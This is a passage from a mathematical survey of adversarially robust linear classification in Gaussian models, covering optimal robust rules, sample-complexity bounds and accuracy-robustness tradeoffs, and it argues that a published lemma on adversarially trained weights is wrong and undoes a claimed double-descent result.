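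max over ‖w‖_Σ ≤ 1 of min over ‖z‖∞ ≤ ε of w·(μ − z).

Here the learner chooses w first and the adversary responds. The expression is linear in w and in z, and both sets are convex and bounded, so von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the opposite order without changing the value. Now the adversary commits to z first, and the learner faces an ordinary problem with class means ±(μ − z). The best weights for that problem are Σ⁻¹(μ − z), and the fraction they achieve is √((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)). The adversary picks the z* in the box that makes this distance smallest. The best weights and the lowest robust error are therefore

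w* = Σ⁻¹(μ − z*) and Φ(−√((μ − z*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z*))).

Bhagoji and colleagues first obtained this result, and Dan and colleagues simplified it to this form. They call 2√((μ − z*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z*)) the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio. Half of it determines the lowest robust error, just as half the ordinary ratio determines the lowest clean error. If every coordinate of μ is at most ε in absolute value, the adversary can choose z* = μ. The two classes then coincide, the ratio is zero, and no classifier does better than random guessing.

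The rule w* also has the lowest worst-case error of any classifier, including neural networks of any size. An adversary can move every positive example by −z* and every negative example by +z* without exceeding the budget. The moved data are again two Gaussian classes, with means ±(μ − z*), and no classifier can have a lower error on them than the value above. The worst-case error of w* equals this value, so no classifier can improve on it.

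### Pairing examples that the adversary can merge

Bhagoji and colleagues reached this conclusion by a more general route, optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. If the adversary can move an example from each class to the same point, every classifier gets at least one of the two wrong. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the adversary can do this when the examples differ by at most 2ε in every feature. Pairing off as many such examples as possible gives a lower bound on the robust error, equal to half the share of the data in pairs. They prove that some classifier achieves this bound for the full distribution. For two Gaussian classes, the best pairing shifts the distributions towards each other by z* and matches the points where they overlap.

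The pairing argument needs no assumption about the data, so they also applied it to 2,000 threes and 2,000 sevens from MNIST. For ℓ∞ budgets, the lower bound on error was almost always zero until ε reached 0.5, the budget at which the adversary can turn any image uniform grey. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression failed on 99% of threes and sevens at a budget of 0.25, so overlap between the two sets of images does not explain its failure. The zero bound is weak evidence about handwriting in general, because with 784 pixels, two images in a small sample rarely come close to each other in every pixel, even if the underlying distributions overlap.

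### Soft-thresholding the means

When Σ = I, meaning that the noise is independent and has variance 1 in every feature, the squared distance is a sum over features. The adversary moves each class mean towards zero by ε, or all the way if it is closer than that. The best weights are

wⱼ = sign(μⱼ) max(|μⱼ| − ε, 0).

This operation is called soft-thresholding. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) uses it to describe the best rule against an ℓ∞ adversary. Bhagoji and colleagues give the adversary's shift as min(μⱼ, ε), which is correct only if no mean is negative. If the noise is independent but has a different variance σⱼ² in each feature, the best rule divides each soft-thresholded mean by σⱼ².

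With μ = (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), Σ = I and ε = 0.6, the ordinary rule has weights w = μ, so w·μ = 5, ‖w‖₂ = 2.236 and ‖w‖₁ = 4. Its clean error is Φ(−2.236) = 1.3%. The adversary reduces w·μ by ε‖w‖₁ = 2.4, which raises the error to Φ(−2.6/2.236) = 12.2%. Soft-thresholding μ at ε gives weights (1.4, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the new rule uses only the first feature. Its clean error is Φ(−2) = 2.3% and its robust error is Φ(−1.4) = 8.1%.

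The ordinary rule does worse under attack because of its weak features. Each has a weight of 0.5 and adds 0.25 to the average margin, but the adversary can subtract 0.3. With that attack, each weak feature lowers the average margin by 0.05 and also adds noise.

The table gives the best rule for other budgets, with all errors in percent.

| Budget | Best weights | Clean error, best rule | Robust error, best rule | Robust error, ordinary rule |
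|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 and four of 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 and four of 0.1 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 and four of 0 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 and four of 0 | 2.3 | 15.9 | 32.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 and four of 0 | 2.3 | 30.9 | 67.3 |

From ε = 0.5 to ε = 2, the best classifier makes the same predictions because only the scale of its single weight changes. Its clean error therefore stops rising, while its robust error keeps growing. At ε = 1.5, the ordinary rule has a higher robust error than random guessing.

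### When the ratio shrinks in proportion

Suppose all the means equal μ₀, and the noise is independent and equally large in every feature. For a budget ε below μ₀, every entry of μ − z* is μ₀ − ε, so the adversarial ratio is 1 − ε/μ₀ times the ordinary one. In the earlier example of 400 features with means ±0.1, a budget of 0.05 halves the ratio from 4 to 2 and raises the lowest error from 2.3% to 15.9%. The best weights keep their direction, so the ordinary rule is also the most robust, and training against the adversary doesn't reduce clean accuracy. The same factor applies if the noise is independent but differs in size between features, because μ − z* is still a multiple of μ.

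When the means are unequal, the budget does not shrink them all by the same factor. In the five-feature example, a budget of 0.6 removes 30% of the strong feature's mean and the entire mean of each weak feature, and the ratio falls by 37%, from 4.47 to 2.80.

Correlated noise can break the proportion even when the means are equal. Let two features each have means ±1, with noise variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.75. The ordinary rule weights them in the proportion 5 to −1, because subtracting a little of the second feature cancels some of the noise in the first. With ε = 0.5, the adversary can lower the ratio from 2.14 to 1 by moving the first feature's means halfway to zero and the second's only a quarter of the way. Moving both halfway would lower it only to 1.07. The best rule therefore ignores the second feature. Its robust error is 30.9%, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary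 rule.

Dan and colleagues use two models to show that problems with the same ordinary ratio can differ greatly in robustness. Both have d features, Σ = I and a budget of 6/√d. In the first model, every mean equals 6/√d. In the second, one mean is 6 and the rest are zero. The ordinary ratio is 12 in both, so without an adversary the best rule errs about once in a billion examples (the paper prints 10⁻⁸, but Φ(−6) is closer to 10⁻⁹). In the first model, the adversary can shift every mean to zero, so the lowest robust error is 50%. In the second, it can only reduce the nonzero mean from 6 to 6 − 6/√d. With 10,000 features, this is 5.94, and the best rule still errs only about once in 700 million examples.

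An ℓ₂ adversary has the same effect on both models. Dobriban and colleagues prove that when Σ = I, this adversary multiplies μ by 1 − ε/‖μ‖₂, whatever the direction of μ. If the classes are equally frequent, the ordinary rule is therefore optimal at every budget below ‖μ‖₂. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ limit comes from the difference in shape between the adversary's box and the round cloud of noise.

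### How many examples it takes

So far the learner has known μ and Σ. Schmidt and colleagues asked how many examples a learner needs when it does not know μ. In their model, μ has length √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about ±1, and the noise has standard deviation σ of at most a constant times d^(1/4). The learner uses the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ as its weights. They prove that a single example is enough for a clean error of 1%. For budgets ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for a robust error of 1%.

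The factor √d follows from the robust-error formula. After n examples, each learned weight is the true mean plus noise of size σ/√n. The noise mostly cancels in w·μ, which stays near d. It doesn't cancel in ‖w‖₁, which sums absolute values and is about 0.8dσ/√n when the noise is large. The formula's numerator, w·μ − ε‖w‖₁, is therefore positive only if n exceeds roughly 0.64ε²σ². When σ is proportional to d^(1/4), this threshold is proportional to ε²√d.

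Suppose every mean is ±1, σ = d^(1/4)/2 and ε = 0.25. Training on one example then gives a clean error below 0.01% at all three sizes in the table.

| Features | Robust error after one example | Examples for a robust error of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about half | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 15 |
| 100,000,000 | nearly 100% | 117 |

The penalty grows slowly but without limit. With the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, two examples are enough to bring the robust error to about 1%. The theorem thus describes how the number of examples required grows with dimension, but is little help in estimating how many photographs a neural network needs.

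Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. They draw each mean from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the learner's best estimates of the means are also normal, with standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d such estimates is about √(2 ln d) times that. If the largest is below ε, the adversary can cancel the whole estimate, and the two classes look identical to the learner. With σ proportional to d^(1/4), every algorithm therefore has an expected robust error of nearly 50% if n is below a constant times ε²√d/ln d.

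The two results leave a gap of a factor of ln d. Bhagoji and colleagues closed it by calculating the lowest possible average error for each n, when each mean is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/m and the noise has variance 1. Their derivation treats a new example as having variance 1 around the estimated mean, mistakenly omitting the 1/(m + n) that comes from the remaining uncertainty about the mean. The omitted term is negligible when m or n is large, and m is large in the setting of Schmidt and colleagues.

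#### Labels, and data that are not Gaussian

Most of these examples do not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that, in the same model, one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones give an accurate and robust rule. This is plausible because the rule learned from that one labelled example already has low clean error, so it can label the others with few mistakes.

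Schmidt and colleagues also showed that the difficulty depends on the distribution. In their second model, every feature is either +1 or −1 and agrees with its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. They consider values of τ proportional to d^(−1/4), for which one example is again enough for clean accuracy. A linear rule can't have a small robust error once ε exceeds 3τ, since each feature's mean is only ±2τ, and even for smaller ε it needs many more examples. But a rule that first rounds every feature to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1 and learns from a single example. So linear rules, which are the best for Gaussian data, can be far from the best for other data.

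MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On a dataset of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

#### The rate at which the best rule is learned

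As n grows, the averaged weights also approach the ordinary rule μ, which is not the most robust rule when the means are unequal. Dan and colleagues instead estimate the mean and covariance, solve for z* with these estimates, and use the resulting weights. They compare the two methods in simulations with 50 features and ε = 0.1. In one simulation, the first mean is 1.1 and the others are 0.1. The lowest possible robust error is then 15.9%, but the robust error of the averaged weights approaches 19.9% as n grows.

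Their main theorem concerns the excess risk, the difference between the robust error of the learned rule and the lowest possible one. For an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio of r, the excess risk of their method is at most of the order

e^(−r²/8) · r · d/n.

They also prove that every learning method has an excess risk of at least nearly this order on some model with the same ratio. Ordinary classification has essentially the same rate, with the ordinary ratio in place of r, so the adversary makes learning harder only by reducing the signal.

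Robustness therefore increases the excess risk by a factor of about e^((r₀² − r²)/8), where r₀ is the ordinary ratio. In the five-feature example with a budget of 0.6, the factor is about 4.6. The paper gives the exponent with the opposite sign, but its conclusion that robust learning is slower is correct.

The rate applies only when there are more examples than features, because the method inverts the estimated covariance matrix, which is otherwise impossible. Schmidt and colleagues can learn from far fewer examples than features, as in the result on √d examples, because they assume that the noise is independent and equal across features.

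### One strong feature and many weak ones

The five-feature example loses only one percentage point of clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where almost all robustness is lost. The first feature equals the correct label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the remaining features is normal with variance 1 and a small mean ηy, so it carries little information about the label.

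Suppose p = 0.95, η = 0.1 and there are 900 weak features. A rule that adds up the weak features has a clean error of Φ(−3) = 0.13%. An adversary with a budget of 0.2 can move each weak mean from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes this rule fail on 99.87% of examples. A rule that uses only the first feature has an error of 5% with or without the adversary.

The conflict applies to every classification rule. After an attack with a budget of 2η, the weak features look like those of the other class, and only the first feature may still point to the true label. But the same combination also occurs naturally, in the 5% of examples from the other class whose first feature is wrong. A very accurate rule must classify those examples by their weak features, so it misclassifies most attacked examples. A rule with clean error δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19% when δ = 1%.

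The soft-thresholded rule also drops the weak features. In a fully Gaussian version of the example, the first feature has mean 1.645 and variance 1, and a classifier that uses it alone has a clean error of 5%. With all 901 features, the clean error is 0.03%. For every budget between 0.1 and 1.645, the most robust rule uses only the first feature, so its clean error is 5%.

### How much clean accuracy robustness costs

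*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) compares the clean error of the most robust rule with the lowest possible clean error in the two-Gaussian model. For small budgets ε, the gap is at most of order ε², which is smaller than examples like this one suggest.

For a small budget ε, the clean error rises in proportion to ε² because the ordinary rule already has the lowest clean error. The budget changes the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near a minimum the error grows with the square of that change.

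For Σ = I and no zero means, the bound is

gap ≤ Φ(−‖μ‖₂ + 2Cε²/‖μ‖₂) − Φ(−‖μ‖₂), with C = d − ‖μ‖₁²/‖μ‖₂².

C measures how unequal the means are in absolute value, and it is zero if they are all the same. The theorem requires ε to be at most ‖μ‖₂²/(2‖μ‖₁) and at most ‖μ‖₂/(2√C). If no mean is smaller than ε in absolute value, there is also a lower bound of order ε², so the rate cannot be improved in general. The upper bound extends to any covariance matrix, and the lower bound to independent noise of unequal size.

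In the five-feature example, C is 1.8 and the theorem covers budgets up to 0.625. At ε = 0.4, its bounds on the gap are 0.14 and 1.1 percentage points, and the true value is 0.48. The quadratic growth is visible at smaller budgets, where the gap rises from 0.016 percentage points at ε = 0.1 to 0.076 at ε = 0.2, nearly five times as much.

The ordinary rule has an average margin of ‖μ‖₂², and the adversary removes ε‖μ‖₁ of it. The first condition on ε limits the theorem to cases where the adversary can remove at most half of this margin. The ordinary rule is then already fairly robust, so replacing it brings little benefit, which is partly why robustness costs little clean accuracy at small budgets. Expanding the robust-error formula for small ε shows that the clean fraction w·μ/‖w‖₂ falls by about Cε²/(2‖μ‖₂) and the robust fraction rises by the same amount.

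This condition is also why the theorem does not contradict the example with many weak features. In the Gaussian version with 901 features, the condition limits the budget to 0.064. At ε = 0.06, the most robust rule still uses the weak features and has a clean error of 0.09%. At ε = 0.1, it uses none of them and has a clean error of 5%. Most of the increase in clean error occurs in the narrow range of budgets where the rule stops using the weak features.

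Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues argue that the gap can stay negligible as the number of features grows. Their example is equal means with equal independent noise, but in that case C is zero and there is no gap, so the example doesn't test the claim. They also determine exactly when the ordinary rule is the most robust one. Every feature with a nonzero weight in the ordinary rule must have a mean of the same absolute value c, where c is at least ε, and the sign of its mean must match the sign of its weight. The means of the unused features may not exceed c in absolute value. Real data will hardly ever satisfy this condition exactly, so some gap is normal, even if it is small.

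### Classes of unequal size

The budget causes a different kind of harm when one class is more common than the other. The best weights remain Σ⁻¹(μ − z*), but the rule needs an intercept of ½ ln(π₊/π₋), where π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the two classes. The adversary shrinks the weights and leaves the intercept unchanged, so the intercept has more influence on the decision. Dobriban and colleagues proved this for ℓ₂ adversaries and concluded that the budget increases the effect of class imbalance.

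An example with one feature, x, shows this. Suppose x has mean 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with variance 1 in both, and the budget is 0.8. If the classes are equally common, the ordinary rule and the most robust rule both predict the sign of x and have a clean error of 15.9%. If 60% of the examples are positive, the ordinary rule's boundary moves from 0 to −0.20 and its clean error falls slightly, to 15.4%. The most robust rule's boundary moves to −1.01, just below the mean of the negative class, so the rule misclassifies about half of the clean negative examples and its clean error rises to 21.5%.

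Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found that this reversal happens whenever the budget is large enough relative to the means. If all means have the same absolute value and the noise is independent, the threshold is half that value. Above this threshold, a slight imbalance between the classes raises the clean error of the most robust rule, even though it makes ordinary classification easier.

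## What a bounded learner outputs, and whether more data hurts, 2020 to 2021

The most robust rule for two Gaussian classes depends on means that a real learner has to estimate. Two papers from 2020 argue that under adversarial training, more data doesn't always give a better classifier, even though it should improve these estimates. The first claims that extra data can widen the gap in clean loss between a robust classifier and an ordinary one, and the second that it can make the robust classifier worse on clean inputs. Both use the linear loss with every weight kept between −W and W. Their formula for the trained weights contains an error, and correcting it changes some of their conclusions.

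### Training one feature at a time

Let u be the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ over the training set. With the linear loss, the robust empirical risk is −w·u + ε‖w‖₁. Minimizing it means maximizing

Σⱼ (uⱼwⱼ − ε|wⱼ|) subject to |wⱼ| ≤ W for every j.

Each weight appears in only one term and has its own limit, so the learner can choose the weights separately. For a positive weight, the term equals (uⱼ − ε)wⱼ, and for a negative weight it equals (−uⱼ − ε)|wⱼ|. Its graph consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. If uⱼ is larger than ε, the term is largest at wⱼ = W. If uⱼ is below −ε, it is largest at wⱼ = −W. For any uⱼ in between, both lines fall away from zero, so the best weight is zero:

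wⱼ = W sign(uⱼ) if |uⱼ| > ε, and wⱼ = 0 if |uⱼ| < ε.

When |uⱼ| is exactly ε, every weight from 0 to W sign(uⱼ) is equally good.

The learner therefore either drops a feature or gives it the largest weight allowed. With u = (2, 1, −0.5), ε = 0.6 and W = 1, the weights are (1, 1, 0). Without an adversary they would be (1, 1, −1). The first two features get the same weight, although the first feature's average is twice as large as the second's.

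### Other limits on the weights

The weights are equal because of the ℓ∞ constraint. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues solve the same problem under ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W for every p ≥ 1.

For p = 1, the absolute values of the weights can sum to at most W, so the learner puts all of W on the feature with the largest |uⱼ|. If that largest value is below ε, all weights are zero.

For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the learner compares the gain from each weight, (|uⱼ| − ε)|wⱼ|, with what the weight uses up of the constraint, |wⱼ|ᵖ. Setting the derivative of the gain minus λ|wⱼ|ᵖ to zero, where λ is a multiplier that enforces the constraint, gives |wⱼ|ᵖ⁻¹ = (|uⱼ| − ε)/(λp). Hence

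wⱼ is proportional to sign(uⱼ) · max(|uⱼ| − ε, 0)^(1/(p−1)),

scaled so that ‖w‖ₚ = W. The table applies these formulas to the same u.

| Constraint | Weights without an adversary | Weights with ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| ‖w‖₁.₅ ≤ 1 | (0.92, 0.23, −0.06) | (0.98, 0.08, 0) |
| ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 | (0.87, 0.44, −0.22) | (0.96, 0.27, 0) |
| ‖w‖₃ ≤ 1 | (0.88, 0.62, −0.44) | (0.95, 0.51, 0) |
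| ‖w‖∞ ≤ 1 | (1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 0) |

With p = 2 the exponent is 1, and the learner soft-thresholds the averages. As the training set grows, these weights approach the direction of the most robust rule for independent noise of equal size. Under the other constraints, the weights generally don't approach that direction, even with unlimited data. In the earlier example with one mean of 2 and four of 0.5, training without an adversary gives a clean error of 1.3% under the ℓ₂ constraint, 2.3% under ℓ₁ and 3.7% under ℓ∞. With 400 features whose means are all 0.1, the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ constraints both give 2.3%, while the ℓ₁ constraint gives 46% because it keeps only one weak feature.

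Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that the constraint also determines when robust and ordinary training agree given unlimited data. Let μ be the mean of yx, and suppose its entries are not all zero. Under the ℓ₁ constraint, agreement requires only that the largest entry of μ in absolute value be at least the budget ε. Under the ℓ∞ constraint, every nonzero entry must be at least ε in absolute value. Under an ℓp constraint with 1 < p < ∞, the nonzero entries must also all have the same absolute value. These conditions hold for any distribution, because the linear loss depends on the data only through μ.

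### The signal that the learner sees

Now let the data follow the two-Gaussian model, where feature j has mean μⱼ > 0 and standard deviation σⱼ. The average uⱼ of n examples is normal with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ/√n. Under the ℓ∞ constraint, the learner gives the feature a weight of the right sign when uⱼ exceeds ε, which has probability

Φ(√n(μⱼ − ε)/σⱼ).

Ordinary training finds the right sign with probability Φ(√nμⱼ/σⱼ). Robust training finds it with the same probability as ordinary training on a weaker signal, μⱼ − ε. If μⱼ = 1 and σⱼ = 2, ordinary training needs 16 examples to reach a probability of 97.7%, while robust training needs 64 when ε = 0.5 and 1,600 when ε = 0.9. In general, robust training multiplies the number of examples needed by (μⱼ/(μⱼ − ε))².

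The robust learner chooses the wrong sign less often than ordinary training does. It makes this mistake only if uⱼ falls below −ε, which has probability Φ(−√n(μⱼ + ε)/σⱼ). With four examples and a budget of 0.9, it chooses the right sign 54.0% of the time, chooses the wrong sign 2.9% of the time, and drops the feature 43.1% of the time. Ordinary training chooses the right sign 84.1% of the time and the wrong one 15.9% of the time. The budget thus sets many correct weights, and most incorrect ones, to zero.

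On clean test data, the average linear loss is −w·μ. Averaged over training sets, it equals

Lₙ = −W Σⱼ μⱼ [Φ(√n(μⱼ − ε)/σⱼ) − Φ(−√n(μⱼ + ε)/σⱼ)].

Correlations between features do not change this formula, because the loss is a sum of one term per feature and each weight depends only on its own feature's average.

When every mean exceeds the budget, each additional example lowers the expected clean loss. By the formula, the probability of the right sign rises towards 1 as n grows, and the probability of the wrong sign falls towards 0.

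*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters* also gives a finite-sample result for features that never exceed A in absolute value. If the absolute value of every mean exceeds the budget by at least τ, robust and ordinary training on n examples with d features give the same ℓ∞-constrained weights with probability at least 1 − 2d·e^(−nτ²/(2A²)). The number of examples needed for a given confidence therefore grows only with the logarithm of d. For 3,072 features, A = 1 and τ = 0.1, about 2,350 examples are enough for 95% confidence.

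According to the theorem's other half, if feature j has a nonzero mean below the budget, robust training has a clean loss at least W|μⱼ| higher than ordinary training, with a probability that depends only on feature j. This is not always true, because the other features can make the difference smaller. Suppose the means are 0.5 and 0.01 and the budget is 1. Robust training usually drops both features, but ordinary training often gets the sign of the second one wrong, and the difference is then 0.49W instead of 0.5W. The stated difference is correct when there is enough data to get every sign right.

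### Two claims about more data

Chen and colleagues compare robust and ordinary classifiers trained on the same number of examples. They use "generalization gap" to mean the difference between the two classifiers' clean losses on new data, not the difference between one classifier's losses on training data and new data.

Chen and colleagues prove that more data can widen this gap, although the conventional view was that more data would narrow it. In the two-Gaussian model, the gap grows with each additional example if the budget is above every mean, and first grows and then shrinks if the budget is below every mean. They prove related results for features that take only the values +1 and −1, and observe the same behaviour in experiments with linear regression.

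A gap can grow simply because ordinary training improves faster. Min and colleagues therefore ask whether the robust classifier's own clean loss can rise. Their main theorem, for independent features with nonnegative means, describes three ranges of the budget, using constants δ₁ < δ₂ < 1:

- If ε is below δ₁ times the smallest mean, every additional example lowers the clean loss.
- If ε is above δ₂ times the largest mean but below the smallest, and μⱼ/σⱼ is the same for all features, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again.
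- If ε is at least as large as the largest mean, the loss rises with every example after some sample size.

The middle pattern is called double descent. By a corollary, when all features have the same mean μ₀ and variance, the rising stage becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ₀ from below.

This second claim conflicts with the formula for Lₙ above, which leaves no room for a rising stage when ε is below every mean.

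### A wrong sign below the budget

Both papers rely on Lemma 10 of Chen and colleagues, which gives the trained weights as

w = W sign(u − ε sign(u)).

The lemma agrees with the solution derived above when |uⱼ| > ε. When |uⱼ| < ε, subtracting ε sign(uⱼ) from uⱼ reverses its sign, so the lemma gives −W sign(uⱼ) instead of zero.

One feature is enough to check this. Let u = 0.5 and ε = W = 1, so the learner maximizes 0.5w − |w| over weights between −1 and 1. The lemma gives w = −1, where the objective is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, the lowest value the constraint allows. Setting w = 0 gives 0, and even w = 1 gives −0.5.

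The proof covers only nonzero weights, but zero is the best weight whenever |uⱼ| < ε. The objective has a kink at zero, so a calculation based on its slope at nonzero weights misses this maximum.

The proceedings pages for the papers by Chen and colleagues and by Min and colleagues carry no erratum, and the 2021 conference version of Min and colleagues' paper keeps the theorems unchanged. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues published the correct weights at a workshop in 2021. They describe their analysis as similar to that of Chen and colleagues and criticize the earlier paper for considering only the ℓ∞ constraint and two families of distributions, but they do not mention that the formulas differ.

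### The gap is half as large

Robust and ordinary training give different weights only on features with |uⱼ| < ε, where ordinary training sets wⱼ = W sign(uⱼ). The lemma sets the robust weight on these features to −W sign(uⱼ), which differs from the ordinary weight by 2W, but the correct robust weight is zero, which differs by W. The true gap is therefore exactly half the published one for every training set, apart from ties where |uⱼ| = ε. This argument does not require the data to be Gaussian.

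Halving a curve does not change where it rises and falls, so the main theorem of Chen and colleagues survives. For a single feature, with a = √n/σ, the corrected gap is

Wμ [2Φ(aμ) − Φ(a(μ − ε)) − Φ(a(μ + ε))].

Let φ be the normal density, which is the derivative of Φ. The gap's derivative with respect to a has the same sign as

2μφ(aμ) + (ε − μ)φ(a(ε − μ)) − (μ + ε)φ(a(μ + ε)).

If ε > μ, the first two coefficients are positive and add up to μ + ε. Both multiply a larger density than the last coefficient does, because aμ and a(ε − μ) are closer to zero than a(μ + ε). So the derivative is always positive, and the gap keeps growing towards Wμ, whereas the published limit is 2Wμ.

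If ε < μ, the middle term is negative and shrinks most slowly as n increases, so it eventually dominates. The gap rises to a single peak and then shrinks to zero. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.9, the gap peaks at 0.39W with about 24 examples and falls to 0.01W at about 2,200.

For features equal to +1 or −1, the gap can rise and fall between neighbouring sample sizes, because the average of a small sample can take only a few values. Suppose a single feature agrees with the label with probability 0.75, so its mean is 0.5, and the budget is 0.4. With one example, the average is always +1 or −1 and the gap is zero. With three examples, the average can also be ±1/3, which is below the budget in magnitude, and the gap is 0.14W. With four, the possible averages are 0, ±0.5 and ±1, and the gap is zero again.

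### The second descent disappears

The correction is a bigger problem for the three ranges of Min and colleagues. The table uses μ = 1 and σ = 2 from their plots, with W = 1 and a budget of 0.9.

| Examples | Clean loss, ordinary training | Clean loss, robust, published formula | Clean loss, robust, corrected | Gap, published | Gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.383 | −0.315 | −0.349 | 0.068 | 0.034 |
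| 4 | −0.683 | −0.340 | −0.511 | 0.343 | 0.172 |
| 16 | −0.954 | −0.204 | −0.579 | 0.751 | 0.375 |
| 100 | −1.000 | −0.383 | −0.691 | 0.617 | 0.309 |
| 400 | −1.000 | −0.683 | −0.841 | 0.317 | 0.159 |

The loss under the published formula falls for the first two examples, rises until about the nineteenth and then falls again, whereas under the corrected formula it falls throughout. The rise comes from training sets whose average, u, lies between 0 and 0.9. The lemma assigns these sets the weight −1, which is wrong for nearly every clean example on the correct side of the boundary. At first, more data makes averages in this range more common, because averages far from the mean of 1 become rarer on both sides.

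With one feature, the published formula produces double descent for budgets between about 0.70μ and μ. The corrected loss falls with n for every budget below μ, so the first part of the theorem holds over a wider range than Min and colleagues state. The second part is false, and so the corollary about an arbitrarily long rising stage is false too. Their plots also show the rise, presumably because the plots were computed from the lemma's weights instead of by solving the training problem numerically.

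In the published version, Min and colleagues add an intuition for the middle range. More data helps the empirical risk approximate the true risk, but it also gives the adversary more examples to corrupt, and for a while the harm can outweigh the benefit. The closed form does not support this, because the adversary lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁ however many examples there are. An additional example is perturbed too, but it does not strengthen the other perturbations or change the average reduction.

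#### Where double descent does occur

Double descent is still possible with the correct weights if the budget lies between the smallest and the largest mean, a case that the theorem of Min and colleagues does not cover. Suppose the budget is 1, W = 1, and there are two features, one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1 and the other with mean 2 and standard deviation 200. The expected clean loss falls from −0.324 with one training example to −0.329 with two, rises to −0.171 with 70, then falls to −0.316 with 400 and −0.744 with 2,500.

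The two features explain the three stages. In small samples, the average of the first feature often exceeds the budget by chance, and the learner uses it. More data shows that its mean is below 1, so the learner drops it and the clean loss rises. The second feature is worth using under attack, but it is so noisy that the learner needs thousands of examples to identify its sign reliably, and by then the benefit of the first feature has gone. The example requires very unequal noise, so it shows only that the pattern can occur.

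### When the budget exceeds the signal

The third part of the theorem survives with one exception. For a single feature with ε > μ, the corrected clean loss falls until about

n = σ² ln((ε + μ)/(ε − μ)) / (2με)

and rises afterwards. This is where the derivative of Lₙ changes sign. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the turning point is 5.5 examples for a budget of 1.1, 2.1 for a budget of 1.5 and 1.1 for a budget of 2. With several features whose means are all below the budget, the total loss rises once n has passed the largest of their turning points.

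The exception is ε = μ, which Min and colleagues include. The average then exceeds the budget half the time at every sample size. As the sample grows, wrong signs become rarer and the corrected loss falls steadily towards −Wμ/2.

For a budget of 1.1, the table adds the expected robust loss, −w·μ + ε‖w‖₁, which is the linear loss on attacked test data.

| Examples | Clean loss, published formula | Clean loss, corrected | Robust loss, corrected |
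|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.283 | −0.333 | 0.356 |
| 4 | −0.202 | −0.442 | 0.084 |
| 16 | 0.113 | −0.421 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.383 | −0.309 | 0.031 |
| 400 | 0.683 | −0.159 | 0.016 |

The clean loss gets worse because the learner gets better at minimizing the robust loss. Any nonzero weight on this feature has a positive robust loss, since the adversary can subtract 1.1 from a signal of 1. The best weight is zero, and the learner finds it more reliably with more data, so it loses the feature's benefit on clean data.

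Under the published formula, the clean loss becomes positive and approaches +Wμ, so a robust learner with plenty of data would learn a weight with the wrong sign and misclassify most clean examples. The correct learner ends with a weight of zero and does not use the feature.

Min and colleagues say that budgets in practice rarely exceed the signal and that they include this case mainly for completeness. Whether budgets exceed the signal depends on how the signal is measured. The theorem compares ε with each feature's mean, so the same adversary can be strong on features with small means and weak on the rest. For example, a budget too small to make one digit look like another may still exceed the mean of many individual pixels.

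### A higher linear loss with a lower error

So far "worse" has meant a higher average linear loss, but with several features, a classifier with a higher loss can have a lower clean error. The earlier example has five features with means 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, independent noise of variance 1 and a budget of 0.6. With unlimited data and W = 1, ordinary training under the ℓ∞ constraint gives every feature a weight of 1, while robust training keeps only the first.

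| Training | Clean linear loss | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −4 | 3.7% | 32.7% |
| Robust | −2 | 2.3% | 8.1% |

Robust training is worse by 2 on the measure that Chen and colleagues use, but it has lower clean error. The constraint forces ordinary training to weight the weak features as heavily as the strong one, which adds more noise than signal. Robust training drops the weak features, which happens to bring its rule closer to the best one for clean data.

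With a single feature, the two measures agree. If a weight of zero means guessing at random, the expected clean error is an increasing linear function of the expected clean loss. With more features, the theorems about the linear loss do not determine how accuracy changes.

### A small model that counts errors

Min and colleagues also prove a result, without using the lemma, for the loss that counts errors in what they call the Manhattan model. The data consist of 2N points in a plane, two at each of N positions along a street. At each position, the positive point lies at height μ and the negative one at height −μ, with μ < 1/4. A classifier is a step function, and it labels points above the step positive. If several classifiers tie for the fewest errors under attack, the learner takes the one closest to zero overall.

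The clean error is zero at every sample size when the budget is below 2μ, but rises with every additional example when the budget is between 2μ and ½.

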